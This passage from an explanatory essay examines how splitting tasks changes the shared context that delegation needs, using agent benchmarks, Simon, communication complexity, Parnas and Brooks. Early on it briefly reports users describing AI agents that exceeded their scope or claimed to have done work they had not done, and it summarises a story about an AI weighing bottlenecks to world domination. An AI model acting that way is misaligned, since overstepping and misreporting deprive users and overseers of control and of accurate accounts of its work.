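# How far task decomposition reduces the shared context needed to delegate work

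## What does a delegator have to share with the person or system doing the work?

Delegation means that one party, the delegator, hands work to another person or system, the worker, and relies on the result. Managers delegate to staff, companies delegate to contractors, and people increasingly delegate to AI agents, programs in which a language model uses software tools to carry out multi-step work. A worker needs to know about the goal, the situation and local customs, and explaining these takes time, sometimes more than the work itself. Task decomposition, which means splitting a task into subtasks and combining their results, can reduce how much each worker needs to be told. How much explanation this saves, and what drawbacks splitting has, are old questions in software design and the economics of organisations. They have become practical again now that AI agents delegate to other AI agents.

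Take the owner of an online tea shop who hires a freelance developer to redesign the shop's checkout page. The developer has to know:

- the goal, which might be that fewer customers give up at the last step, or only that the page should look less dated;
- the constraints: the payment company stays, the shop never stores phone numbers, and the page must work before the Christmas rush;
- the present state, meaning what the page does now, which code produces it and what the previous developer tried;
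- the conventions for naming things in the code, showing prices and addressing customers;
- how the owner will judge the result, and whether anyone else has a say.

Shared context is what the delegator and worker must both know for the work to turn out as wanted. Researchers who study AI agents have drawn up similar lists by looking at what goes wrong without it. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, examined agents' failures on 33 simulated office tasks and settled on four headings: goal, constraint, input and context. "List top customers" lacks a constraint, since "top" could refer to revenue or number of orders. "Use the latest dataset" lacks an input, and "Send the report to the team" lacks context, because a newcomer can't tell which team. Their scheme puts the criteria of success under the goal, but the two can differ. In the tea shop, for instance, the owner might want more sales,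 while the business partner who signs off the page mostly cares about how it looks.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegating involves assigning authority and responsibility as well as dividing up the work. A developer who divides her own week into five pieces has decomposed the job but not delegated any of it. The transfer of authority matters because no brief covers everything. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) argue in *Babysitting AI Agents* that people who give an agent a loosely worded task unavoidably also give it discretion over how to do it. They found 4,367 Reddit posts in which users described an agent handling a task in a way they had not wanted, such as exceeding its scope or claiming to have done something it hadn't. Sharing more context reduces the room for such surprises but does not eliminate it.

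Now suppose the developer becomes a delegator too, and passes on parts of the job, called subtasks, to three colleagues. One draws the page, another writes the code that takes payments, and a third writes the confirmation email. The interface between two subtasks is what the people doing one must know about the other for the pieces to fit. The email writer has to know how the payment code signals a successful payment and what an order number looks like, but doesn't need to know how the money moves. "Payment succeeded" is an abstraction, a description that keeps what matters for a purpose and leaves out the rest, here a long exchange between the shop, the payment company and a bank.

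Coordination cost is the time, messages and errors involved in fitting the parts together, rather than in doing the parts themselves. It includes the meeting about order numbers and the afternoon lost because the page showed prices with tax and the email showed them without. For small jobs, coordination can use up all the time that delegating saves. Anthropic's guide for programmers, *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, advises against delegating quick fixes.

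### What the worker has, can find, or must hear from the delegator

The owner has to explain much less than the developer has to know. The developer already knows what a checkout page is and how to build one, and can read the existing code, the sales figures and the payment company's manual. The owner has to share only what nobody else knows: why the redesign is happening now, the promise about phone numbers if nobody wrote it down, and the partner's taste.

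Pu and colleagues turned this idea into a formula. They had a language model break the instructions for a task into separate pieces of information and score each piece twice, at 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality measures whether the task would fail without the piece, and guessability whether an agent could infer it from the rest. The priority of a piece is then

$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability}).$$

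A piece scores zero if it is vital but obvious, or obscure but irrelevant. To test the scores, Pu and colleagues deleted pieces and ran agents on the incomplete instructions. They called a gap "outcome-critical" if the agents always failed, and "benign" if the agents reliably filled it in and succeeded. On one set of tasks, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded every time with full instructions, given three tries. It succeeded on 60.5% of the versions with one piece missing and 38.7% of those with two. When it could ask a simulated user questions, those rates rose by 13.2 and 41.9 percentage points, respectively. The researchers had deliberately chosen outcome-critical gaps for half the set, so the results show how much such gaps can lower success rates but are weak evidence of how common they are.

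Looking things up can also take a lot of time. The evaluation group METR had outside contractors fix problems in its software that its staff had also fixed. METR's 2025 report, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gives both groups' times for four problems.

 

METR found that the contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as staff. Writing simple comments in ten files, for example, took a staff member five minutes and a contractor 93. Some of the gap came from general knowledge that the contractors lacked, since they had to look up tools the staff used daily. Much of the rest came from the contractors' unfamiliarity with that particular code. Four problems from one team can't support a general ratio, but they do show that a delegator may still need to explain things the worker could look up, since ten minutes of explanation might have saved an hour of reading.

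AI agents pay the same price in a different currency. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, took 48 computer tasks and wrote seven versions of each: one complete, and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either vague or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its information and operates its tools), for 20,160 runs in all. The three kinds of gap did quite different damage:

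| What the instructions left unclear | Main effect, compared with complete instructions |
|---|---|
| Goal | Agents completed the task less often, by 57.2 percentage points |
| Context | Agents used about 66,600 more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), with no gain in success |
| Constraints | Agents obeyed the constraints less often, by 73.0 points, while completion fell by only 2.1 |

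Part of the drop for unclear goals came from agents that stopped to ask questions, which nobody answered in this experiment. It is also unsurprising that agents broke rules nobody had told them. The 2.1 is the worrying number, because a developer who doesn't know about a rule may not notice that anything is missing. A developer who doesn't know the goal gets stuck or asks, and one who doesn't know the code reads it, but one who has never heard about the phone numbers builds a working page that asks every customer for one. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would let them complete much of the unfinished work, but that most of the broken constraints would stay broken. That makes sense if an agent has no reason to ask about a rule it doesn't suspect exists.

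A worker can fail to use information it already has access to. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on tasks that experienced professionals had drawn from their own jobs. In one experiment they cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, dropping hints such as where in the attached files to find certain data. Expert graders found that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, did worse, even though the data were still in the files. The main tests excluded tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge, which people have but have never written down, so they left out the work where the delegator probably has the most information that the worker lacks.

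Delegators are badly placed to judge what to pass on. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people tend to leave out what seems obvious to them. The tea shop's rule about phone numbers may go unmentioned because everyone at the shop has followed it for years. Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar error among experienced staff, who overestimate what a junior knows and give instructions with too little detail.

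Questions from the worker help, but the delegator can't answer all of them. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of agents that question a simulated user before starting on a software problem, treats a question as good if it bears on success and a typical user can answer it. The tea shop's owner can say who the customers are but not which function calculates the postage. The worker therefore has to find some information without the delegator's help, however good the brief is.

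### Does the burden grow faster than splitting can reduce it?

All this is a nuisance for a checkout page, but it might be a serious obstacle for much harder work. That possibility came up in 2021 in the comments on "Potential Bottlenecks to Taking Over the World", a short story by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. In the story, an AI explains why world domination would take it at least 15 years. One reason is that it can't coordinate reliably even with copies of itself once their models of the world diverge. A reader asked why that would be such a problem. Wentworth replied that what people want may make sense only within their own picture of the world. If so, he wrote, a delegator would have to convey much of that picture to get good results, and in practice would need more and more shared background as tasks became more complex.

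Wentworth said this would be a major barrier even for an AI only if the required background rose very rapidly with the complexity of the task and breaking complex tasks into simpler ones took prohibitive effort. He thought the second condition was realistic for complex tasks in practice. He called the scenario as a whole plausible but did not believe it, citing the hypothesis that different minds tend to settle on the same high-level concepts. The reader also doubted it, because people are good at chunking concepts into layers of abstraction, which are much easier to communicate than a whole model of the world.

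A little arithmetic shows why Wentworth needed both conditions. Say that a worker who does a job of $n$ parts alone needs $n^a$ units of background, and that $k$ workers could instead take equal shares. Each of them then needs $(n/k)^a$ units, and together they need

$$k \left(\frac{n}{k}\right)^a = k^{1-a}\, n^a.$$

With $a = 2$, one worker doing all 100 parts of a job needs 10,000 units of background. Ten workers doing ten parts each need 100 units each, or 1,000 in total. A steep rise in background is therefore a reason to split the job, and it becomes a barrier only if splitting takes a lot of extra work. With $a = 1$, splitting reduces each worker's load but leaves the total unchanged. With $a$ below 1, splitting raises the total. This happens when most of the background is common to every part, so each new worker has to learn the same house rules.

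There is little evidence on how steeply the required background rises. The closest thing to a measurement is in the AI company Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025, which compared how much text business customers gave its model Claude with how much Claude produced, across about two thousand kinds of task. The customers paid for both input and output, so they had a reason to supply no more context than the job needed. Tasks with 1% more input had 0.38% more output. This seems to imply that doubling the output takes about six times the context ($2^{1/0.38} \approx 6.2$), which would fit Wentworth's scenario.

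But a regression line can't be inverted like that when the fit is loose, and this one explains only 29% of the variation. Assuming an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope for predicting input from output is $0.294 / 0.382 \approx 0.77$, so tasks with twice the output have about 1.7 times the input, which is less than proportional growth. Output length is a rough measure of complexity, though, and the data cover only tasks that companies had already found worth giving to Claude. Anthropic's own example of a hard case is a sales strategy that depends on what account executives know but never recorded. Jobs like that, which Wentworth's scenario is about, would mostly be missing from the sample.

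The reader's reply about abstraction leaves out the effort of establishing shared abstractions. "Guest checkout" needs little explanation because the owner and developer both learned long ago what it means. For a new kind of problem, somebody first has to find the useful chunks and teach them to the others.

The arithmetic above leaves out the same labour, because it assumes that the job divides into ten equal pieces, that nobody has to work out how to divide it, and that the ten workers never need to talk. In current AI systems, an agent called an orchestrator splits the task and assigns the parts. For example, the lead agent in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* plans a search and creates other agents, called subagents, to run it in parallel. Each subagent does one part in its own context window, which is the text a language model can take into account at one time.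 According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent in the company's programming tool normally doesn't have access to the conversation that led to its task. It starts from a message the main agent writes, along with any standing instructions for the project.

We therefore need to consider three things separately: what each worker must know, what whoever divides the job must know, and what the workers must tell each other. One can shrink while the others grow. If the tea shop's developer divides the job into twenty pieces instead of three, each colleague has less to learn, but the developer has to understand the whole checkout in more detail, and there are far more places where one person's order number has to match another's.

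## How much information must cross a split, at the least?

Workers who split a job still have to learn something about one another's parts, and how much they have to learn largely decides whether the split is worthwhile. Suppose a job takes 1,000 pages of background, which divide without overlap into ten parts of 100 pages, and each part's interface takes two pages to describe. One person doing the whole job has to read all 1,000 pages. A worker on one part has to read its 100 pages plus two pages for each of the other nine interfaces, or 118 pages. If each interface takes 50 pages to describe, each worker has to read 100 + 9 × 50 = 550 pages. The ten workers then read 5,500 pages between them, compared with 1,000 for one person doing the whole job.

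Cutting the job more finely helps only up to a point. With $m$ parts and interfaces of $s$ pages, each worker reads

$$\frac{1000}{m} + (m-1)s$$

pages. With two-page interfaces the best number of parts is 22 or 23, and each worker reads about 87 pages. With 50-page interfaces it is four or five, and each worker reads 400, so cutting that job into ten was already overdoing it.

Splitting a job in two layers leaves each worker less to read than splitting it into the same number of pieces in one layer. Say each team divides its 100 pages into ten pieces of ten pages, again with two-page interfaces. A worker on one piece reads those ten pages, 18 pages about the team's other pieces and 18 pages about the other nine parts, or 46 pages in all. If a hundred workers had split the job in a single layer, each would have had to read 10 + 99 × 2 = 208 pages. Two layers require less reading because each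 of the other teams' parts has a single description, however many pieces it contains. A third layer, with one-page pieces, would raise the total to 55 pages, because each worker's own piece would be nine pages shorter but there would be 18 more pages of descriptions to read. And if the interfaces between the ten main parts take 50 pages each, every worker has 450 pages to read about other parts, however small the worker's own piece is.

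The model assumes that every worker needs every interface and that interfaces stay the same length however we split the job. Despite these simplifications, interface length clearly matters a great deal, so we need to know what makes an interface two pages long in one job and 50 in another.

### Why a short summary is sometimes enough

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist Herbert Simon (1962) answered part of this question with an imaginary building. No heat passes through its outer walls. The walls between rooms let a little heat through, and the thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles let through more. At first the cubicles have very different temperatures. A few hours later the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

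Simon described the building with a table of numbers $r_{ij}$, each giving the rate at which heat flows between cubicles $i$ and $j$ per degree of temperature difference. The rate is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles with no wall in common. Simon called a system with this pattern nearly decomposable. Each part behaves almost independently of the others over a short time, and over a long time depends on them only through aggregates, here the average temperatures of the rooms.

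A room with three equal cubicles at 10, 20 and 30 degrees shows why averages are enough. Heat moves so easily between the cubicles that all three get close to 20 before much heat has crossed into the next room. From then on, the flow through the wall is almost the same as if the whole room had started at 20. Someone forecasting the temperature next door can therefore use this room's average instead of its three separate temperatures and add only a small error.

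Simon thought that departments in an organisation work much like rooms, since most people deal mainly with a few colleagues. A two-page interface is plausible if the parts of a job affect each other weakly or slowly, so that each worker needs only an occasional total or average from the other parts. The person writing the tea shop's confirmation email can probably work for days without news of the payment code.

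Simon warned that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among all conceivable systems, though common in nature. The economy only partly fits the pattern, because consumers buy from most industries and so tie them all together. A tax rule can likewise tie together the work on a checkout page, its payment code and its email. The rule affects all three, so however those jobs are divided, more than one will involve it.

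What workers can observe can also make a job divisible. Another of Simon's examples is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Opening it by trial and error would take about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. Ten people could then take one dial each and open the safe without communicating, whereas without the clicks nobody could tell whether their own dial was right.

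Whether a summary is good enough also depends on the question. A room's average temperature helps forecast the temperature next door, but you can't tell from it whether any cubicle has reached 30 degrees. For some questions, mathematicians have worked out how short the summary can be.

### The fewest bits that can settle a question

In *Some complexity questions related to distributive computing*, Andrew Yao (1979) considered two people who each hold information the other can't see. They want to answer a yes-or-no question about both pieces together, so they take turns sending bits (zeros and ones), following a protocol, which is a set of rules agreed in advance for who sends what. The communication complexity of the question is the number of bits the best protocol needs in the worst case. It is never much more than the length of one person's information, because that person can send all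 of it and wait for the answer.

Suppose two clerks at a large shop check the same million orders, one for payment errors and the other for delivery errors. Each produces a list of a million digits, with a 1 for each faulty order and a 0 for each good one. Their manager could ask them:

| Question | Usual name | Bits needed for certainty | Bits needed with a very small chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
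| Is the total number of 1s even? | Parity | 1 | 1 |
| Are the two lists identical? | Equality | about 1,000,000 | about 80 |
| Did the clerks mark entirely different orders? | Disjointness | about 1,000,000 | about 483,000 |

Each of these questions fits on one line, so the length of an instruction is a poor guide to how much the workers must tell each other. At eight bits per character and 2,500 characters per page, 80 bits is ten characters of text, 483,000 bits is about 24 pages, and a million bits is 50 pages.

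Parity is easy because one clerk can count the 1s and report whether the count is odd. Even the exact count would take only 20 bits, enough to write any number up to a million. Yao used a similar example, whether the sum of two numbers is odd. An aggregate is enough to answer these questions, as in Simon's building.

To be certain whether their lists are equal, the clerks must exchange at least a million bits. A proof of this has to cover every possible protocol, so it can't assume that the clerks compare their lists digit by digit. Suppose some protocol always gave the right answer with fewer than a million bits. There would then be fewer possible conversations than possible lists, so for some two different lists, A and B, the clerks would have the same conversation when both hold A as when both hold B. Now give A to one clerk and B to the other. Each clerk receives the same messages as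 before and so sends the same replies, and the clerks wrongly conclude that their lists are identical.

If the clerks can live with a small chance of error, they can compare short "fingerprints" of their lists instead. Razborov, in *Communication Complexity*, describes how this works for lists of $n$ digits:

1. The clerks agree beforehand on a prime number $p$ between $3n$ and $6n$.
2. Each clerk treats the digits $x_1, \dots, x_n$ as the coefficients of a polynomial, $g(t) = x_1 + x_2t + x_3t^2 + \dots + x_nt^{n-1}$.
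3. The first clerk picks a random whole number $t$ from 0 to $p-1$, works out the remainder when $g(t)$ is divided by $p$, and sends both $t$ and the remainder.
4. The second clerk does the same calculation with the other list, using the same $t$, and declares the lists identical if the remainders match.

For example, with $p = 13$ and $t = 3$, the list 1011 gives 1 + 9 + 27 = 37, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 13. The list 1001 gives 1 + 27 = 28, which leaves 2. The remainders differ, so the lists must be different. Of the 13 values the first clerk could have picked for $t$, only 0 would have given both lists the same remainder.

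Identical lists always pass the test. Different lists pass only if the difference between their polynomials leaves no remainder at the chosen $t$. That can happen for fewer than $n$ of the $p$ possible values of $t$, so the clerks mistake different lists for identical ones less than a third of the time. For a million orders, $t$ and the remainder take 22 or 23 bits each, and doubling the number of orders adds only about two bits in total. A larger prime makes mistakes rarer. With one just above $10^{12}$, different lists pass less than once in a million times, and the two numbers take 40 bits each, which gives the 80 in the table.

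The clerks could send even less if they had prepared together. Suppose they both have a book of the same 20 random selections from the million orders. For each selection, the first clerk reports whether the number of marked orders in it is odd. Two different lists give the same answer for a random selection half the time, so they would match on all 20 less than once in a million times. The message is only 20 bits, but the clerks have had to share a book of 20 million digits beforehand. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (Roughgarden, 2015) shows that shared random numbers can never save more than roughly $\log n$ bits compared with private coin tosses.

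### When randomness does not help

No fingerprint works for disjointness, even though the problem resembles equality. In 1992 Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger, and also Razborov, proved that the number of bits must grow in proportion to $n$ even if the clerks toss coins and accept being wrong a third of the time. In *From Information to Exact Communication* (2012), Braverman, Garg and colleagues found the exact rate when the chance of error must be negligible, which is about 0.4827 bits per order. If the clerks also want to know which orders they both marked, they need about 1.49 bits per order, or almost 1.5 million bits in all.

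A fingerprint works for equality because changing a single digit changes the result for almost every $t$. But neither clerk's list alone shows which orders both clerks marked. Razborov's proof used a particularly hard case. With a million orders, each clerk would mark exactly 250,000, and the two lists would share either one marked order or none. Neither clerk could tell which of their 250,000 marks might be the shared one.

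Lists like these are far from random. If each clerk had marked a quarter of the orders at random, the lists would share about 62,500 orders, and the clerks could safely answer "no" without exchanging anything. *Communication Complexity of Disjointness under Product Distributions* (Hunter, Milojević and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that if the two lists are statistically independent, the clerks need only about $\sqrt{n}$ bits, times a constant that depends on how much error they accept. For a million orders, $\sqrt{n}$ is 1,000. The number of bits needed can rise again as one list gives more information about the other.

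Two programmers who agreed to change different files, and want to check that they did, have lists that are correlated in much the same way as those in Razborov's hard case. But they have probably changed only a few files, which makes the check easier. Braverman and colleagues showed that if neither list has more than $k$ marks, about $2.9k$ bits are enough, however many files there are. With 1,000 marks each, that is about 2,900 bits, compared with about 20,000 for one programmer to name every file they marked out of a million.

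### Choosing the cut, and allowing questions

The figures for the two clerks apply when one checks for payment errors and the other for delivery errors. If each clerk instead checks half of the million orders for both kinds of error, each can see whether any order in their half has both, and one bit from one clerk lets the other answer the disjointness question with certainty. One bit is also enough for equality. The manager has to choose this division before the work starts, because clerks who have already filled in their lists would each have to send half a million digits to rearrange them.

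The better division gives the digits that have to be compared to the same person, much as the strongest flows of heat in Simon's example stay within rooms. Some jobs can't be divided this way. If the manager also wants to compare orders from the same customer, the clerks should divide the work by customer. But if orders from the same warehouse need comparing too, dividing by either customer or warehouse will probably separate some orders that have to be compared.

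The minimum also depends on whether the clerks can talk back and forth or one of them has to send everything in a single message, like a written brief. Roughgarden gives an example where the difference is enormous. Restated in terms of people, both clerks have a register showing which of a million people know each other. One clerk has a list of people who all know each other, and the other has a list of people who are all strangers to each other. The lists can have at most one person in common, and the clerks want to know whether there is one.

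With a single message, the number of bits has to grow in proportion to the size of the register. In a conversation, fewer than 1,000 are enough:

- If the first clerk's list includes someone who knows fewer than half the people on the register, the clerk names that person, which takes 20 bits. If the person isn't on the second list, both clerks cross off everyone whom that person doesn't know. Nobody they cross off can be on the first list, and the register shrinks by at least half.
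- Otherwise, the second clerk names someone who knows at least half the register. If that person isn't on the first list, both clerks cross off everyone whom that person knows, and again at least half the register goes.
- If neither clerk can name anyone, the lists have nobody in common, because everyone on the first knows at least half the register and everyone on the second knows fewer.

Twenty rounds are enough to cover a million names. The single message is much longer because it has to work for any list the other clerk might hold. A delegator who writes a brief and takes no questions has a similar problem, though it is hard to say how often the difference would be this large in ordinary work.

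### What the bit counts leave out

Yao's measure doesn't count computation, so a short message can still require a lot of reading and calculation. Before sending 80 bits, the first clerk has to read a million digits and evaluate a polynomial that may have nearly a million terms. A long message isn't always a burden, since a computer network can carry a million bits in a fraction of a second, while a person would need an hour or more to read 50 pages.

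The theory also assumes that the two parties have already agreed on their rules. *The Complexity of Communication* (2014) asks readers to imagine that the two once lived on the same planet and settled the rules there, ten years before they received the numbers they have to compare. Yao's count excludes the communication needed to settle them. For a delegator and a worker who have just met, agreeing on the rules may take most of the communication. The clerks' fingerprints work only if both know the prime, the formula and the sequence in which to list the orders. If one clerk lists them by date and the other by customer, the fingerprints will almost certainly differ even when the clerks have marked the same orders. If one counts a parcel sent in two boxes as two orders, the protocol will still produce an answer, but to a different question from the one the manager asked.

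## What can be hidden behind an interface, and who has to know the whole?

By the early 1970s programmers routinely split large programs into modules, parts that different people could write separately. Textbooks praised this but usually didn't explain how to choose the parts. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, divided one small program in two ways to show how much the choice matters.

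The program makes an index in which a reader can find a title by looking up any word in it. It takes a list of titles and forms the "circular shifts" of each one by moving the first word to the end, again and again, until every word has had a turn at the front. It then prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. From the titles "green tea" and "tea for two" it would produce:

- for two tea
- green tea
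- tea for two
- tea green
- two tea for

Parnas estimated that a good programmer could write his example program in a week or two, so nobody would divide it among teams. He asked readers to treat it as a large project anyway, because a real one would be too big to cover in a paper.

### Two ways to cut one program

The first split follows the order in which the computer does the work. An input module reads the titles and stores them in memory, four characters to each storage slot, with a table of where each title starts. A shift module makes a second table listing the title number and starting address of every shift. An alphabetizing module sorts that table, an output module prints the text that the sorted table points to, and a master control module runs the other four in turn. Parnas expected most programmers to choose something like this because they had learned to begin with a flowchart.

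Under this split, everyone has to know how the titles are stored in memory. The people writing the output module, for example, need to know that characters are stored in groups of four, which spare character marks the end of a word, and how both tables refer to addresses.

For the second split, Parnas began with decisions that were difficult or likely to change, and hid each one inside a single module. One such decision was how to store the titles. A line storage module handles that, and the rest of the program accesses the text through a few functions. For example, CHAR(2,3,1) returns the first character of the third word of the second title. A programmer who uses CHAR has to know its name and what the three numbers mean, but not how the titles are stored in memory.

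A circular shifter offers similar functions for the shifts, as if all five were stored titles. It might store them or work out each character on request. An alphabetizer offers a function, ITH, which gives the number of the shift that comes first, second and so on in alphabetical order. ITH(1) is 4 here because "for two tea", which comes first alphabetically, is the fourth shift the program forms. With input, output and master control, that makes six modules. Parnas called the principle information hiding.

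He then listed five decisions that somebody might want to change later, and worked out which modules each change would affect:

| Decision that might change | Modules to alter if the split follows the steps | Modules to alter if each module hides a decision |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the titles in memory at once | All five | Line storage |
| Packing characters in fours | All five | Line storage |
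| Making a table of shifts instead of storing each in full | Shift, alphabetizing, output | Circular shifter |
| Sorting everything in advance instead of finding each entry when needed | At least alphabetizing and output | Alphabetizer |

That comes to at least 16 alterations under the first split and five under the second. But the comparison is biased toward the second split, because Parnas designed that split around changes like these. If a customer wanted each entry to show the page on which the title appears, the second split would need changes to at least the input, line storage and output modules.

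The splits also differ in what the teams must settle before they can work separately. Under the first, they have to design the tables and memory formats together, which Parnas thought would be a major part of the whole job. Under the second, they mainly have to agree on the names of the functions and on what goes in and out of each, so they can start working separately much sooner. Even these interfaces take a fair amount of writing for a program that one person could finish in a fortnight. Parnas's 1971 report of the same title spells out three of them, at about two typed pages each, including what should happen if someone asks for a title that doesn't exist.

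Parnas pointed out that the two splits could produce exactly the same running program, with the same tables and methods. The saving therefore comes entirely from where the program is divided, and it benefits the people who write, read and change the code. Hiding data doesn't make the program more efficient and may slow it down, because the modules have to call one another constantly. To avoid this, Parnas proposed a tool that would copy short functions directly into the places that use them, as many compilers now do.

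Parnas also found that one of his own interfaces revealed more than necessary. It specified that the shifts would be ordered title by title, each group starting with the title itself. The other modules only needed a guarantee that every shift was there once, and a way to find the title it came from. Promising a particular order ruled out a version in which the circular shifter produces the shifts in alphabetical order and the alphabetizer has nothing to do. Parnas called this a design error. He saw it only in hindsight, even in such a small program, so people who split large projects will presumably make many such mistakes.

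### Showing everybody everything

IBM had tried the opposite policy in the 1960s on OS/360, the operating system for its System/360 family of computers. Fred Brooks, who managed the project, described it in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Every programmer had a workbook containing all the project's objectives, specifications and memos. Within six months, each copy was about five feet thick. About 150 changed pages arrived each day for each copy, and the Manhattan offices alone had about 100 copies, so the programmers there had to file 15,000 pages a day between them, which began to take up a significant part of their working time.

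Brooks switched to microfiche, which saved a million dollars. But he thought something was lost when people no longer had to file each new page by hand, because filing had at least made them look at it.

Brooks knew of Parnas's proposal and rejected it. Hiding the inside of a module works only if the interface is complete and precise, and Brooks thought that relying on this was "a recipe for disaster". In one of his examples, a programmer runs into trouble and makes a function slower, assuming that other programs will rarely use it, while a neighbour is designing a major part of the system that depends on that function being fast. An interface that lists only the function's name and the answers it gives would not show the change. The workbook at least gave the neighbour a chance to notice it.

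Twenty years later, in *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years* (1995), Brooks wrote, "Parnas was right, and I was wrong." He gave the workbook's eventual length as more than 10,000 pages. He now believed that information hiding was the only way to raise the level of software design. It copes better with change and lets programmers build from large ready-made pieces instead of single statements.

The concession doesn't settle the original objection. Brooks still held that either approach could end in disaster, and that hiding the detailed meaning of an interface leads to bugs. He also warned that ready-made pieces take a lot of work to produce, because someone has to generalise, test and document them before strangers can use them. He gave up only the remedy of showing everybody everything. The neighbour probably had little chance of noticing that a function had become slower if the news came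 among 150 other pages.

### Who makes the cut

Whoever decides what to hide can't work from the interfaces, because they don't exist yet. Parnas could list the decisions likely to change because he knew the index program thoroughly and had used his split in undergraduate projects. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks gives the task to a technical director, who identifies the parts, specifies how the system will look from outside and sketches its internal structure. He considers this at least a full-time job on a large project, and thinks the director can't delegate it without the design losing its unity. The director has to know enough about each part, though not every detail, to judge what the people working on the other parts can do without.

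Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark of Harvard Business School call the results of this work design rules. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (2002) distinguishes between hidden modules, in which decisions affect nothing outside the module, and visible modules, which embody rules that the designers of the hidden modules must obey. In the tea shop, the form of an order number and the choice to show prices with tax would be design rules, while the layout of the confirmation email could be hidden. A design rule is shared context that somebody has fixed in advance and everybody affected has to learn, so changing it later means going back to all of them.

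Baldwin and Clark's main example was IBM's System/360. Before it, engineers had to design every new computer from the ground up because all the parts of a machine depended on each other, according to a passage from their book in Harvard Gazette's *Computers that are more than the sum of their parts* (2000). IBM instead fixed common rules for a whole family of machines. Baldwin's *Design rules: past and future* (2023) describes how this led other companies to make devices that plugged into IBM's computers, without IBM's permission and despite its lawsuits. By 1980 more than 200 new firms had entered the industry, and 80% of them made modules rather than whole systems.

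These firms were outside IBM and didn't share its aims, but they could build parts that fitted because the connection points IBM had designed for its own devices were quite simple. This is strong evidence that a good interface can replace a lot of context. It helps that customers can tell fairly easily whether a device works by plugging it in, whereas a sales strategy is harder to check.

Baldwin (2007) calls places like these "thin crossing points" in *Where do transactions come from?*. She argues that companies tend to trade there because it costs them little to define, count and pay for what changes hands. The tea shop can buy payment processing from another company because both can count payments. Work that needs a lot of back-and-forth should stay inside one organisation, or at least in a group whose members don't charge each other for every exchange.

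Baldwin describes a way to find the points in an existing process where few dependencies cross. It involves listing every task, asking the people who do each one whose work or information they need, and marking the answers in a square table with the tasks along both sides. The tasks are then reordered to group the marks into blocks. For example, a website's layout and wording might depend on each other, and so might its payments and refunds. If the tasks are listed as layout, payments, wording, refunds, the marks look scattered. Moving wording next to layout reveals two blocks, each of which could be a module.

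Real lists are far longer, and the interviews take people away from their work. People may not realize that they know about a dependency. Baldwin reports that most companies don't go to the expense and instead discover their dependencies through errors, bugs and bottlenecks. The method also needs a process that is already running, so it can't help someone divide up a new kind of job.

Experience with an older kind of job can mislead. In an interview with The Innovation Show, Clark gave the example of the Chevrolet Vega, a small car that vibrated apart on the test track. Its makers had decades of unwritten knowledge about how to fit the parts of big cars together, and much of it no longer applied. *Making Design Rules*, a case study of a radical change in tyre manufacturing, likewise found that the company had to revise its rules as engineering knowledge changed.

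Even current rules may need discussion. *Does Modularity Coordinate?*, a theoretical article about software platforms and the apps that run on them, argues that rules about the inside of an app tend to be fluid and ambiguous. Developers and the platform's owner then have to talk to settle what the rules mean, so separating the apps from the platform saves less communication than it was supposed to.

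### Can a manager see the cut in advance?

Two writers on an online forum disagreed about this in a dialogue called *How to partition teams to move fast?* One advised managers to divide teams at "low-dimensional" interfaces, where only a few things have to match. Changing one part of a design usually means adjusting several others, and one person who can see all the trade-offs does this better than two people who have to explain them to each other. Many fields already have divisions that work. Builders separate plumbing from electrical work, and early SpaceX had separate owners for structures, avionics, propulsion and launch.

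The other writer agreed that such cuts are excellent where they exist, but expected managers to get them wrong at first and then act as if they were right. In an invented example, a worker wants to check plans with another team, whose job is to make a big pile of rocks. The manager says the two teams' products only have to fit together in one specified way, and asks whether the worker has a particular dependency in mind. The worker doesn't, and so proposes to start by clearing away all the company's rocks, which the interface doesn't forbid. The manager's question sounds reasonable, but it can't reveal a dependency that hasn't been discovered yet.

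One writer thought that relying on a presumed separation would often do more harm than good, partly because teams would overlook solutions that involve both sides of the boundary. Another disagreed, arguing that a well-placed boundary keeps closely linked decisions together and so gives a designer more room to find good solutions.

They did agree that the parts of a job that depend on each other most should have the best communication between them. The sceptic added that in unfamiliar work nobody knows at first which parts those are, so a team should start by talking widely and cut back later. It should also avoid decisions that would be hard to reverse if two parts turned out to be connected. A later commenter argued that the problem determines where it can be divided well, so a manager has to work to discover those divisions and can't just choose them.

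Both sides offered only examples. Parnas and IBM both successfully divided the work in advance, but for kinds of product they already knew well. For a first attempt at something new, the sceptic's advice looks safer.

Once a project is divided, staff have to spend time tracking how the parts affect each other. According to the dialogue, when Boeing designed its 777 airliner, each team had an integration manager who tracked how the team's changes would affect other teams and called a joint meeting if they clashed. The dialogue also quotes *Industrial Megaprojects*, a book based on a database of 13,000 projects, which reports that the size of a project's core team depends more on the number of subprojects than on the budget. Adding a $2 billion gas-processing unit to an existing site takes a core team of 20 to 35 people, and adding two such units takes no more. Breaking a chemical complex of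 the same cost into two subprojects adds another 10 to 12 people.

### The Mars Climate Orbiter

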